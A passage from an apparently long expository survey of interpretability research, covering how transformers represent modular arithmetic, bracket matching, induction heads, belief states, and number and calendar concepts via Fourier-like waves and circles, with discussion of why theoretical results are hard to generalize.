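| 2a + b | addition, with a doubled first | 50% |
| ab + b | multiplication: (a + 1)b | 50% |
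| a² + ab + b² | none apparent | 80% |
| a³ + ab | none apparent | 90% |
| a³ + ab² + b | none apparent | did not generalize |

The networks of Power and colleagues had failed on the last formula too.

Furuta and colleagues explain the pattern by factorization. In their account, powers of a + b or a − b are easy, while a² + ab + b² is hard because it doesn't factor. But it does factor modulo 97, into (a − 35b)(a − 61b), though a network that used this would have to form two different sums and then multiply them. The easy formulas need only one group operation, once the inputs or answers have been renamed. This doesn't explain why (a − b)³ needed 50% of the table and (a + b)³ only 30%.

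Renaming the inputs can also make a task harder to learn. The table for 2a + b is the addition table with its rows in a different order, so it should be exactly as easy as addition for a network with separate weights for each input. But this transformer passes both numbers through the same embedding. To run the clock algorithm at frequency k, it would need that embedding to supply waves of frequency 2k for a and k for b, which is probably why 2a + b took more data.

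The renaming also explains some odd-looking spectra. For addition, the embedding and output weights were concentrated at a few frequencies. For a² + b², the output weights were still sparse, but the embedding resembled the one for multiplication, where all frequencies were about equally strong and cosines dominated. This is what we should see if the network applies the addition algorithm to squares. The lists cos(wa²) and sin(wa²) have the same value at a and −a, so a Fourier transform finds only cosines in them. The combined strength of the two lists is also the same at every frequency, by a classical result of Gauss. For powers of a + b, the renaming affects the answer instead of the inputs, and Furuta and colleagues found the reverse pattern, with a sparse embedding and output weights like those for multiplication.

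Multiplication itself is similar. *The Discrete-Log Clock* describes features that are waves in the exponents, and such a wave spreads evenly over the ordinary frequencies. A researcher who uses the wrong basis can therefore see a flat spectrum and miss a very simple structure.

Furuta and colleagues also took parts of networks trained on one task and froze them in networks learning another. A frozen embedding from addition could keep a network from learning multiplication, even when it trained on 90% of the multiplication table. The attention and neuron layers transferred much better. Those trained on multiplication sped up the learning of addition, and vice versa. This makes sense if both networks add angles and differ mainly in which number they place at which angle. However, frozen layers trained on subtraction couldn't even be reused for subtraction, so a failed transfer is weak evidence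 that two algorithms differ.

Training on several formulas at once sometimes helped. A network trained on 30% of the examples for each of a² + b², (a + b)² and a² + ab + b² generalized better on the third than a network trained on the third alone. Furuta and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the operations. They don't mention that a² + ab + b² is half the sum of the other two. The network could therefore have built the hard formula from the two easy ones, but nobody has checked whether it does.

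For the hard formulas, interpretability has produced few results that a theory could match. Furuta and colleagues tracked the sparsity of a network's embedding during training on a² + ab + b². The embedding never became sparse, but the network also failed to generalize, so this is little evidence of what a successful network would look like. They also admit that, except in a few cases, they couldn't derive the exact algorithm even where the spectra had a clear pattern.

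### Bracket languages

Bracket matching has a precise rule but lacks the kind of group structure the theorems use. The sequence "[()]" is valid, while "([)]" isn't, because a closing bracket has to match the most recent open bracket. A programmer would keep the open brackets on a stack and check the top one. Earlier work had reported attention heads that attend to the most recent open bracket, and theorists had constructed a transformer that works the same way.

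Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, show that a transformer doesn't need such attention. They limit how many brackets can be open at once and prove that a two-layer transformer can generate the language at any length with uniform attention, which gives every earlier token the same weight.

For example, suppose each opening bracket adds its type to a slot for its depth, and the matching closing bracket subtracts it. The prefix "[()(" then has these contributions:

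| Token | Slot for depth 1 | Slot for depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| [ | + square | 0 |
| ( | 0 | + round |
| ) | 0 | − round |
| ( | 0 | + round |
| Total | square | round |

The contributions of the closed pair cancel, so the total represents only the brackets that are still open. The deepest of these is round, so the only closing bracket allowed next is ")". Uniform attention averages the contributions instead of summing them, but a later normalization step removes the difference in scale. Because the attention is uniform, an attention map of this network would be uninformative.

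Their Theorem 1 generalizes this example. It assumes that the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Let V be the vector that a bracket contributes in the second layer, and let s be the attention score that the current token gives it. For optimal predictions at every length, a matching pair must satisfy

$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}\,V_{\text{open}}+e^{s_{\text{close}}}\,V_{\text{close}}=0.$$

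Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. To show that the condition is necessary, the proof inserts more and more copies of one matching pair into a prefix. If the pair didn't cancel, its contribution would eventually outweigh everything else, and the network could no longer identify which earlier bracket was still open. With a large enough final stage, the condition is also sufficient. It fixes the ratio between the attention to an opening bracket and the attention to its partner, but it doesn't restrict how attention is divided among depths or types. Many attention patterns are therefore optimal, including uniform ones.

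A second theorem covers networks that are only nearly optimal on sequences of length N. A matching pair must still nearly cancel, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A corollary extends this result to training with sufficiently small weight decay.

These results don't contradict the margin theorems. A memorizing network also solves modular addition perfectly, so waves could be singled out only by comparing norms. Wen and colleagues prove that all the good solutions share a property, but they don't determine which solution has the smallest norm. The margin theorems therefore leave open whether training would consistently produce one kind of attention.

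Their experiments suggest that it doesn't. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head on sequences with two types of bracket and at most four open at once. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most attention patterns didn't resemble a stack. The patterns also differed between runs. The table gives the average squared distance, on one prefix, between the attention patterns of networks trained from 40 random starts.

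| Networks | Average variation in attention |
|---|---|
| Standard, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Standard, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| First layer restricted to type and depth | 0.24 |
| Random attention patterns, for comparison | 2.85 |

So two standard networks differed nearly as much as two random patterns. Restricting the first layer reduced the variation by about 90%, although Theorem 1 still allows many patterns in that setting. Training or the architecture must make some of those patterns more likely than others, and the theory doesn't explain why.

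Attention patterns are only part of a network's algorithm, however. Two networks with very different attention could both work by cancelling matched brackets, much as clocks and pizzas can share an abstract template. Wen and colleagues tested the balance condition, which describes this shared method. On prefixes of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training, networks that violated the condition more tended to be less accurate. Adding a penalty for violations improved accuracy. The theory therefore predicted a measurable property of these networks, but that property was a relation between several parts and couldn't be seen in any one of them.

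A similar theorem applies to weights. If a random transformer is large enough, deleting some of its weights can make it approximate almost any smaller transformer. For any one weight matrix we choose to inspect, two networks pruned this way can share that matrix and still compute different functions. This proves that such pairs exist among pruned random networks, but it doesn't show that trained networks are equally ambiguous. Wen and colleagues note that their results don't conflict with work that reconstructs a whole circuit, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition.

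### Induction heads

Theory and observed structure also agree outside modular addition. Morwani and colleagues mention one example, a margin result for logical formulas in which no variable appears twice, such as "(A and B) or (C and D)". Bronstein and colleagues proved in 2022 that in ReLU networks with fixed output weights, the neurons of every solution with the largest margin align with the clauses in brackets. These clauses play the role that frequencies play in modular addition.

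Induction heads are a better-known case. An induction head is an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and predicts what followed them. In the sequence A B A A B A, the current token is the final A. Its earlier occurrences were followed by B, A and B, so an induction head that weights them equally predicts B with probability 2/3. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues described such heads in trained language models in 2022, before there was a theory of how training produces them.

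*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) analyzes the training of a simplified two-layer transformer. In its task, each position in a sequence has a parent, an earlier position whose token influences it. The pattern of parents stays the same throughout training, but the probabilities that connect a token to its parent change from one sequence to the next. The network has to store the pattern in its weights and estimate the probabilities from the current sequence.

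They prove that if the pattern is a tree, gradient descent makes each position in the first attention layer attend to its parent. The second layer can then find earlier positions whose parents held the relevant token and use what came next. If each token's parent is the token before it, the result is an induction head.

The proof relies on mutual information, which measures how much one token reveals about another. Early in training, the gradient for the attention between two positions grows with the mutual information between their tokens. By the data processing inequality, information can only be lost along a chain, so a token's parent is the most informative earlier position. For example, in a chain of 0s and 1s where each token differs from the one before it 10% of the time, it differs from the token two positions back 18% of the time, so the previous token reveals more about it.

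| Distance between the two tokens | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information in bits | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The gradient is therefore largest for the immediate predecessor, and attention settles there.

This result goes further than the margin theorems in that it follows training and specifies which positions the first layer will attend to. Nichani and colleagues have no such proof for patterns that aren't trees, but they built a network by hand that spreads the pattern over several attention heads, and found that trained transformers learned the same construction. Li and colleagues say that it remains hard to explain theoretically how transformers do modular addition, even though the task looks simpler.

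A follow-up, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), addresses when induction heads appear. For a minimal task and a modified transformer, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues prove that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights, and find that only three of those dimensions matter for the appearance of the induction head. The time until it appears grows with the square of the context length. This doesn't predict the exact training step, but nobody has derived a comparable law for grokking in modular addition.

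The proofs in both papers rely on a pattern of dependence between positions that the researchers built into the data. This pattern doesn't need group structure, but it has to stay fixed while everything else about the sequences is random. If it also varied, the gradient would contain no consistent signal.

### Belief states

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a theory of prediction that does not involve neural networks. The paper's data come from hidden Markov models. Such a model is always in one of a few hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to a new state with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the tokens, so the best possible predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates these probabilities after every token. This list of probabilities is called a belief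 state.

Suppose a source emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle forever. An observer who joins at an unknown moment would use the bits they see to update their beliefs about where the source is in the cycle.

| Tokens seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
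| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The first and last rows give the same prediction for the next token, but the beliefs differ, and so do the predictions for later tokens. Even a network trained only to predict the next token needs to represent this difference somewhere to predict well, because it has to predict again after the next token.

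With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle. For some sources, the points an observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on such a source would contain this shape in its residual stream, the activations that each layer reads and adds to. They fitted a linear map from the activations to the beliefs and found the fractal. For a second source, in which several different beliefs make the same next-token prediction, they found the geometry spread over several layers instead of in the last one.

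The result is striking because a fractal is hard to produce by accident and the prediction came before the measurement. But the theory specifies only what information an optimal predictor must keep. It does not derive the linear arrangement of that information from the architecture or from gradient descent. A linear fit also shows only that the beliefs can be read from the activations. Showing how the network computes and uses them takes further evidence, as with periodic weights in modular addition.

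In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues studied single-layer transformers trained on a family of hidden Markov models. Exact belief updating goes through the tokens one at a time, while an attention layer handles them in parallel. The researchers changed the equations for optimal prediction to respect this limit, then derived the attention pattern, the embeddings and the vectors that attention should pass on. The trained transformers matched these predictions closely. The derivation uses the transition probabilities of the source, which the researchers had chosen themselves but which nobody knows for ordinary text.

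## Arithmetic and cyclic concepts in language models

Language models learn from ordinary text that nobody selected for its algebraic structure, yet researchers have found waves in how these models represent numbers and circles in how they represent weekdays and months. The evidence comes from simple questions, such as 15 + 93 or "what month is six months after August?", and mostly from models much smaller and older than today's leading systems.

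Studies of language models usually describe a wave by its period, the number of steps in one cycle. A wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and the value of a wave of period 10 depends only on the last digit. The last digit of an ordinary sum wraps around as a modular sum does, even though the sum itself doesn't, so waves could still be useful.

### Rough size and last digits

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, to add two numbers, each up to 260. They chose that limit because GPT-2-XL represents every number up to 520, the largest possible sum, as a single token, the unit of text a language model processes. The model got 99.74% of the held-out sums right.

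They then converted the output of each layer into logits, as if it were the last layer. Between layers 20 and 30 of the 48, the model's top prediction was often within 10 of the right answer but rarely exact. Some layers raised the logits of all numbers near the answer. Others raised the logits of all numbers with the same remainder as the answer, such as every even number when the answer was 108. A Fourier transform of the logits showed long-period waves, as well as sharp peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

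Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these waves by removing either the long ones or the short ones (periods of about 10 or less) from the outputs of the attention layers, the neuron layers or both.

| Layers changed | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Neurons | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the neuron layers, the model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 and still get the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the neuron layers mainly estimate the size of the sum, while attention mainly works out remainders. The claim about remainders is less certain. Removing the short waves lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points when done only in attention and by 2 when done only in the neuron layers,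 but by 73 when done in both, so the neuron layers must also carry much of the information about remainders.

The short waves came from pretraining on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random weights, it reached only 94.4% accuracy and lacked the short-wave peaks. GPT-2-small reached 54% from random weights, but 100% with all five random seeds when its number embeddings were copied from the pretrained model and frozen.

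They found similar spectra in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) without fine-tuning either model. They couldn't examine the internals of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but all the errors these models made were multiples of 10. This is weaker evidence for waves, since a program that added digit by digit and sometimes failed to carry would make the same kind of error.

### Numbers on a helix

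Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, went from the waves to a proposed algorithm. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly. They described the activations for a number a by

$$h_a=C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top},$$

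with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a fitted matrix C. A circle combined with a steady climb makes a helix, so they call this shape a generalized helix.

They tested it with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the fitted value for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose.

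| What they patched in (GPT-J) | Rise in the right logit |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine main directions of variation | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The helix fitted in the correct order did worse than the nine main directions on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the activations probably also contain other information about the numbers.

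In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into logits. About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to answer 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs of these neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b recovered about three quarters of the performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this procedure the clock algorithm. But they don't know how the neurons produce the helix for a + b from the helices for a and b, the step that distinguishes the clock from the pizza algorithm in small networks. They suspect the model uses trigonometric identities but couldn't isolate the calculation. The account also fits Llama3.1-8B less well, which they attribute to its different type of neuron layer.

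All of these sums fit in single tokens. Longer numbers need several tokens, and the model has to carry between them. *Close enough?* (2026), a paper on multiplication errors, describes earlier work on ten-digit sums where answers tended to be off by one because noise pushed an internal carry signal across a digit boundary.

### One algorithm or many small rules

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic was then offering to customers. They found two parallel paths for addition, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit.

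Two such paths are enough to determine the sum. For 47 + 28, suppose the rough path places the sum in the range from 68 to 77 and the other path gives a last digit of 5. Any ten consecutive numbers contain each last digit once, so only 75 fits. The model doesn't have to carry a 1, and the rough estimate can be several units off. GPT-2-XL's long and short waves have much the same roles as the rough and last-digit paths.

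In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that individual neurons carry out. They classified neurons by the problems that activate them. One neuron in layer 30 matched two rules, one for results from 4 to 6 and one for results with the digits 005. The tokens it promoted most were "5", "005" and "05".

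These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to a range of results helps determine the size of the sum, as long waves do. A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 has a period of 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose their three models to match those of Nikankin and colleagues, and many of the neurons they examined had periodic inputs.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the neurons work together as a system or as a collection of separate rules. Separate rules could cover some sums poorly, whereas a rotation works the same way for every pair of numbers. The fitted waves failed to recover a quarter of the performance, so some of the rules may be irregular. A later study of calendar questions gives better evidence because it shows how a group of neurons combines.

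### Calendar questions

A question about months resembles modular addition with p = 12, and one about weekdays resembles it with p = 7. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for groups of features that can't be reduced to separate single directions, and found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. They obtained the features with sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations into many features with only a few active at once.

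They also report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions that add days or months. To test this, they fitted a circle to the activations, patched in the fitted point for a different day or month, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Kantamneni and Tegmark later used the same kind of test for the helix. A matching change shows that the model uses the circle, but the model might either rotate around the circle to reach the answer or use it only to identify the month and then calculate in some other way. The test can't distinguish these possibilities, because patching the input changes the answer in both cases.

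In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition and then converts the sum back to the cyclic concept. For "six months after August", it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. When the added time was at most one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours.

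They first located where the addition happens. For each piece of information, such as the starting month, they trained a small set of directions so that swapping activations along those directions between two prompts would change the answer as expected. At the last token, just before the neurons of layer 18, they could swap the starting month and the number of months to add with over 95% accuracy. Just after those neurons, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the answer itself instead. The last token did not yet have a circle for the answer month, which appeared reliably only from layers 22 to 25.

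The best evidence comes from patching activity between different kinds of question. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so a model that added on a circle of twelve months would not need to distinguish them. But when Feucht and colleagues copied the activity from month questions into plain addition prompts, the model wrote different numbers for the two sums. It wrote the predicted number in over 60% of cases and never wrote the name of a month. Copying the activity from 6 + 8 into a month question tended to produce February.

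The model sometimes wrote 114 instead of 14, and the team counted these answers as matches. They suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds in these tasks. The waves they found would also produce this confusion, because their periods (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

The patching also showed where many errors come from. For month questions the model answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the patched activity still gave the right sum in 63% of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum (30 in this example) into a month. Feucht and colleagues didn't analyze how the model makes that conversion.

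### Twenty-eight neurons

In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, do most of the addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. Nearly all the neurons that mattered for problems about months, weekdays or hours were among these 28.

The neurons form clusters, one for each period. *A geometric calculator*, an interactive page from the interpretability company Goodfire, works through parts of the August example. The table below also includes period 20 and the possible sums.

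| Period | Position of 6 | Position of August (8) | Position of the sum | Sums up to 24 that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | every even number |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4, 14, 24 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14 |

The last digit alone would leave April, February and December as possible answers, so the model must also use the longer periods. The short periods help separate the right answer from its neighbors. When Feucht and colleagues removed the two neurons with period 2, probability shifted from the right answer to those neighbors.

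A single neuron in these clusters looks like a narrow rule. One, for example, combines a signal for hours that are multiples of 5 with a signal for offsets that leave remainder 1 when divided by 5. But the summed outputs of a cluster point to the right position on its circle, much as the neurons in He and colleagues' small network give the right answer only as a group. The heuristic account therefore describes individual neurons in this layer, while the wave account describes their sum.

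The neurons also suggest how the model might multiply waves, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. Llama's neuron layers are gated, so each neuron takes two readings of its input and multiplies them. In calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons took one reading from each number. Multiplying these readings gives a function of a times a function of b, as the clock's identities require. In plain addition, however, all 28 neurons mixed the two numbers in both readings, so the explanation is incomplete even for this model.

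Feucht and colleagues also steered the answers to calendar questions with waves fitted to plain addition, but they had to make the waves ten times as large as normal. They take this as a sign that later layers also use other information. They tested only Llama-3.1-8B and only forward questions, not ones like "four months before July".

### Between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues report that the circles in language models represent time as continuous, so a point between Monday and Tuesday might stand for Monday evening. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, with further checks on Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, but found seven separate states arranged in a circle.

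Moving activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer changed the model's output slowly near each weekday and quickly between weekdays, as if the model were switching from one day to the next. Adding a time of day to the prompt moved the activation toward a neighboring day, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size.

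The researchers then asked the model for a time with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle, fitted to the difference between early and late times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model represents the time of day in a direction outside the circle.

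Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations moved toward the center but stayed close to the line from the center to one of the two days. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are naturally discrete and may be especially likely to show this pattern, and that researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity marks the states a model uses.

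### Where periods of 2, 5 and 10 come from

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model examined, including newer and larger ones such as Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The same peaks appear with older methods that only assign a vector to each word, and in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text.

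A peak at period 10 therefore doesn't show that a model can use last digits. Suppose the numbers 0 to 7 have the one-dimensional embeddings 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21, 30 and 31. The embeddings of odd numbers average 1 higher than those of even numbers, so the list contains a wave of period 2. But the best single threshold for separating odd from even classifies only five of the eight numbers correctly. Fu and colleagues prove that such a wave can be arbitrarily strong while a linear classifier barely beats guessing.

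Researchers trained transformers with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, changed the text in various ways, and tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. The classifier's score is 0 at chance and 100 when perfect.

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most one number per sequence | 45.0 |
| Cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
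| Numbers exchanged between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

The spectra were nearly identical in all five cases, so how often each number occurs is enough to produce the peaks. The model must also learn from numbers in context for the last digit to be readable. Architecture matters too. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had larger peaks than the transformer but scored near chance. Fu and colleagues criticize earlier work, including that of Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, for inferring modular structure from spectra. The criticism doesn't affect the ablations in those papers, which tested whether the networks used the waves.

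Last digits became readable gradually during training on text, without the sudden jump seen in grokking. Remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed nearly unreadable. This fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B is surprisingly unable to do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24.

Training on arithmetic alone can also produce these features, depending on how the model splits numbers into tokens. With three digits per token, the model must calculate each output token of a nine-digit sum modulo 1,000, and its embeddings encode remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. If every number fits in one token, the task requires no modular arithmetic, and what the network learns varies with the optimizer and the random seed. This probably explains why GPT-2-XL developed no peaks when Zhou and colleagues trained it from random weights on sums.

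The number base determines the periods. Models trained on sums in base 15 learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the classifiers did no better than chance; 16 is not a product of two coprime factors greater than 1.

### Circles from word statistics

For the circle of months, there is also a mathematical derivation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive it from how often words occur near each other. Let P with one index be the frequency of a word and P with two indices the frequency with which two words appear together. They work with the matrix

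$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

which is positive for words that appear together more often than chance would predict. Earlier work had shown that simple word-embedding models, such as word2vec, learn the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

The main assumption is that the score for two months depends only on the time between them, so March and May have the same score as June and August. The part of the matrix that covers the months is then unchanged when every month shifts by the same amount. This symmetry makes the eigenvectors waves, as it did in the derivation from the addition table.

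For a small example, suppose each of the four seasons has a score of 1.0 with itself, 0.1 with each neighboring season and −0.6 with the opposite season.

| Eigenvector | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Sine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.6 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

Subtracting the average embedding removes the constant row. The two largest remaining rows place winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. The shape is a circle rather than an ellipse because the sine and cosine have equal eigenvalues.

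For months, Karkada and colleagues find that the scores fall roughly exponentially with the time between them. If σ is the distance over which they fall, in units where a year has length 2, then with many evenly spaced words the wave with n cycles per year has a height proportional to

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}.$$

With σ = 1, the second and third waves are about a half and a third as tall as the first, so the first determines the overall shape and the others add ripples. A similar calculation for historical years, which don't repeat, gives an open curve.

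The predicted shapes closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and also matched the internal representations of a large language model. In a harder test, the researchers deleted the statistics for every pair of months from the matrix, and the circle remained. They attribute this to other seasonal words. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August, so these words contain enough information to order the months. The deletion affects only 144 entries, while the leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words.

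The proofs apply to models that give each word one fixed vector, whereas a language model adjusts a word's representation to its context. For example, "May" can be a month or a verb. When the prompt makes clear that it means the month, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer, which the theory doesn't cover. The results of Gupta and colleagues are compatible with the theory, because it predicts where the seven weekday names lie and doesn't require the points between them to mean anything.

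The theory explains how a model represents the months, but not how it adds them. Word2vec arranges the months in a circle although it never has to answer a question about them, so finding such a circle in a language model is no evidence that the model adds by rotation. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has the circle but adds in base 10. The theory also doesn't explain the number waves that Llama uses for this addition, because the waves it predicts get steadily smaller as their periods get shorter, with no peaks at periods of 2, 5 or 10. Nobody has derived the 28 neurons, or any other addition circuit in a pretrained model, from the training text.

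## Why the agreement has been hard to repeat

The researchers who proved the modular addition theorems chose their task, so they could also choose conditions that made the proofs possible. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* assumes the complete table, one-hot inputs, a squared activation and infinitely small training steps. Nobody can arrange all of these conditions for ordinary text or photographs. Some have approximate versions that might hold there, but others fail completely.

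### A complete and symmetric table

The proofs can treat all examples alike because shifting the numbers leaves the addition table unchanged. They also need the complete table so that products of waves with different frequencies sum to zero.

When cells are missing, the cancellation is only partial. This changes the useful part of the gradient, which involves all three of a neuron's weight lists. If the network starts from random weights and trains on a random share f of the cells, we can calculate that the cosine similarity between this part and its full-table counterpart is about √f. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

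| Share of the table used for training | 100% | 80% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the full-table gradient | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The condition therefore fails gradually. When the training set is 30% of the full table, as it was for Nanda and colleagues, the component specific to the training set is about 1.5 times as large as the component shared with the full table.

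Text is at the far end of this scale. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences, and large models train on trillions of tokens, so even three-token contexts can't all appear. There is also no general way to rename words without changing the language. Averages may still have a symmetry. For the months, Karkada and colleagues only needed word-pair statistics to depend on the time between two months. This requirement is much weaker, but only some groups of words meet it.

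### A basis that separates the problem

The training equations for modular addition split into independent parts when written in terms of waves, because those waves are eigenvectors of every shift matrix in the addition table. Other datasets may not have matrices that share eigenvectors, so theorists look for a basis they can compute from the data.

This works for deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinear step between them. Saxe and colleagues showed that such a network can learn the singular vectors of the correlation matrix between inputs and outputs one after another, starting with the strongest. Each pair of singular vectors is an input pattern and the output pattern that goes with it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, gives the equation for a two-matrix network with suitably prepared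 inputs and starting weights:

$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a).$$

Here a is how much of a pattern the network has learned, s is the pattern's strength in the data, and τ sets the time scale. Anyone can compute the correlation matrix for any dataset without knowing how the task works.

This method works on any dataset, but it finds no structure in modular addition. Each value of either input occurs exactly once with every answer, so the correlation matrix is zero after we subtract the averages. The structure appears only when we consider both inputs and the answer together, and three-way tables generally have no equivalent of singular vectors. The methods that do find the structure need an unusually regular table.

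Simon and colleagues list modular arithmetic among the nonlinear cases that theorists can solve, but acknowledge that each "captures a slice" of learning and that no unified framework has emerged. They also point to regularities in natural data. Many images and sounds have power-law spectra and can be represented well with the same general-purpose wavelets, which are short, localized waves. Word frequencies also follow a power law. But these regularities describe the data as a whole, whereas the waves in modular addition come from the relation between inputs and answers. Nobody knows the corresponding relation for most natural tasks.

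### Neurons that learn separately

The margin proof optimizes one neuron at a time. The early-training equations also treat each neuron as evolving independently, which stops being accurate once the logits have grown. In deeper networks, neurons depend on each other from the start, because later layers take the outputs of earlier layers as input.

An approximate version exists for very wide networks. If the output is an average over the neurons, each neuron responds to the population as a whole and hardly at all to any other single neuron. In this setting, called the mean-field limit, theorists can track the distribution of neurons instead of every weight. Such a theory could predict the share of neurons that learn each frequency, but not which frequency a particular neuron learns.

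It is unclear whether real networks are wide enough for this. Simon and colleagues use the name "Discretization Hypothesis" for the belief that real networks are noisy approximations of infinite ones, and they acknowledge that nobody has made it precise or proved it. Even at unlimited width, a theory of the neurons alone would leave out the learned embedding, which probably coordinates the neurons in the five-frequency transformer.

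### Training close to the optimum

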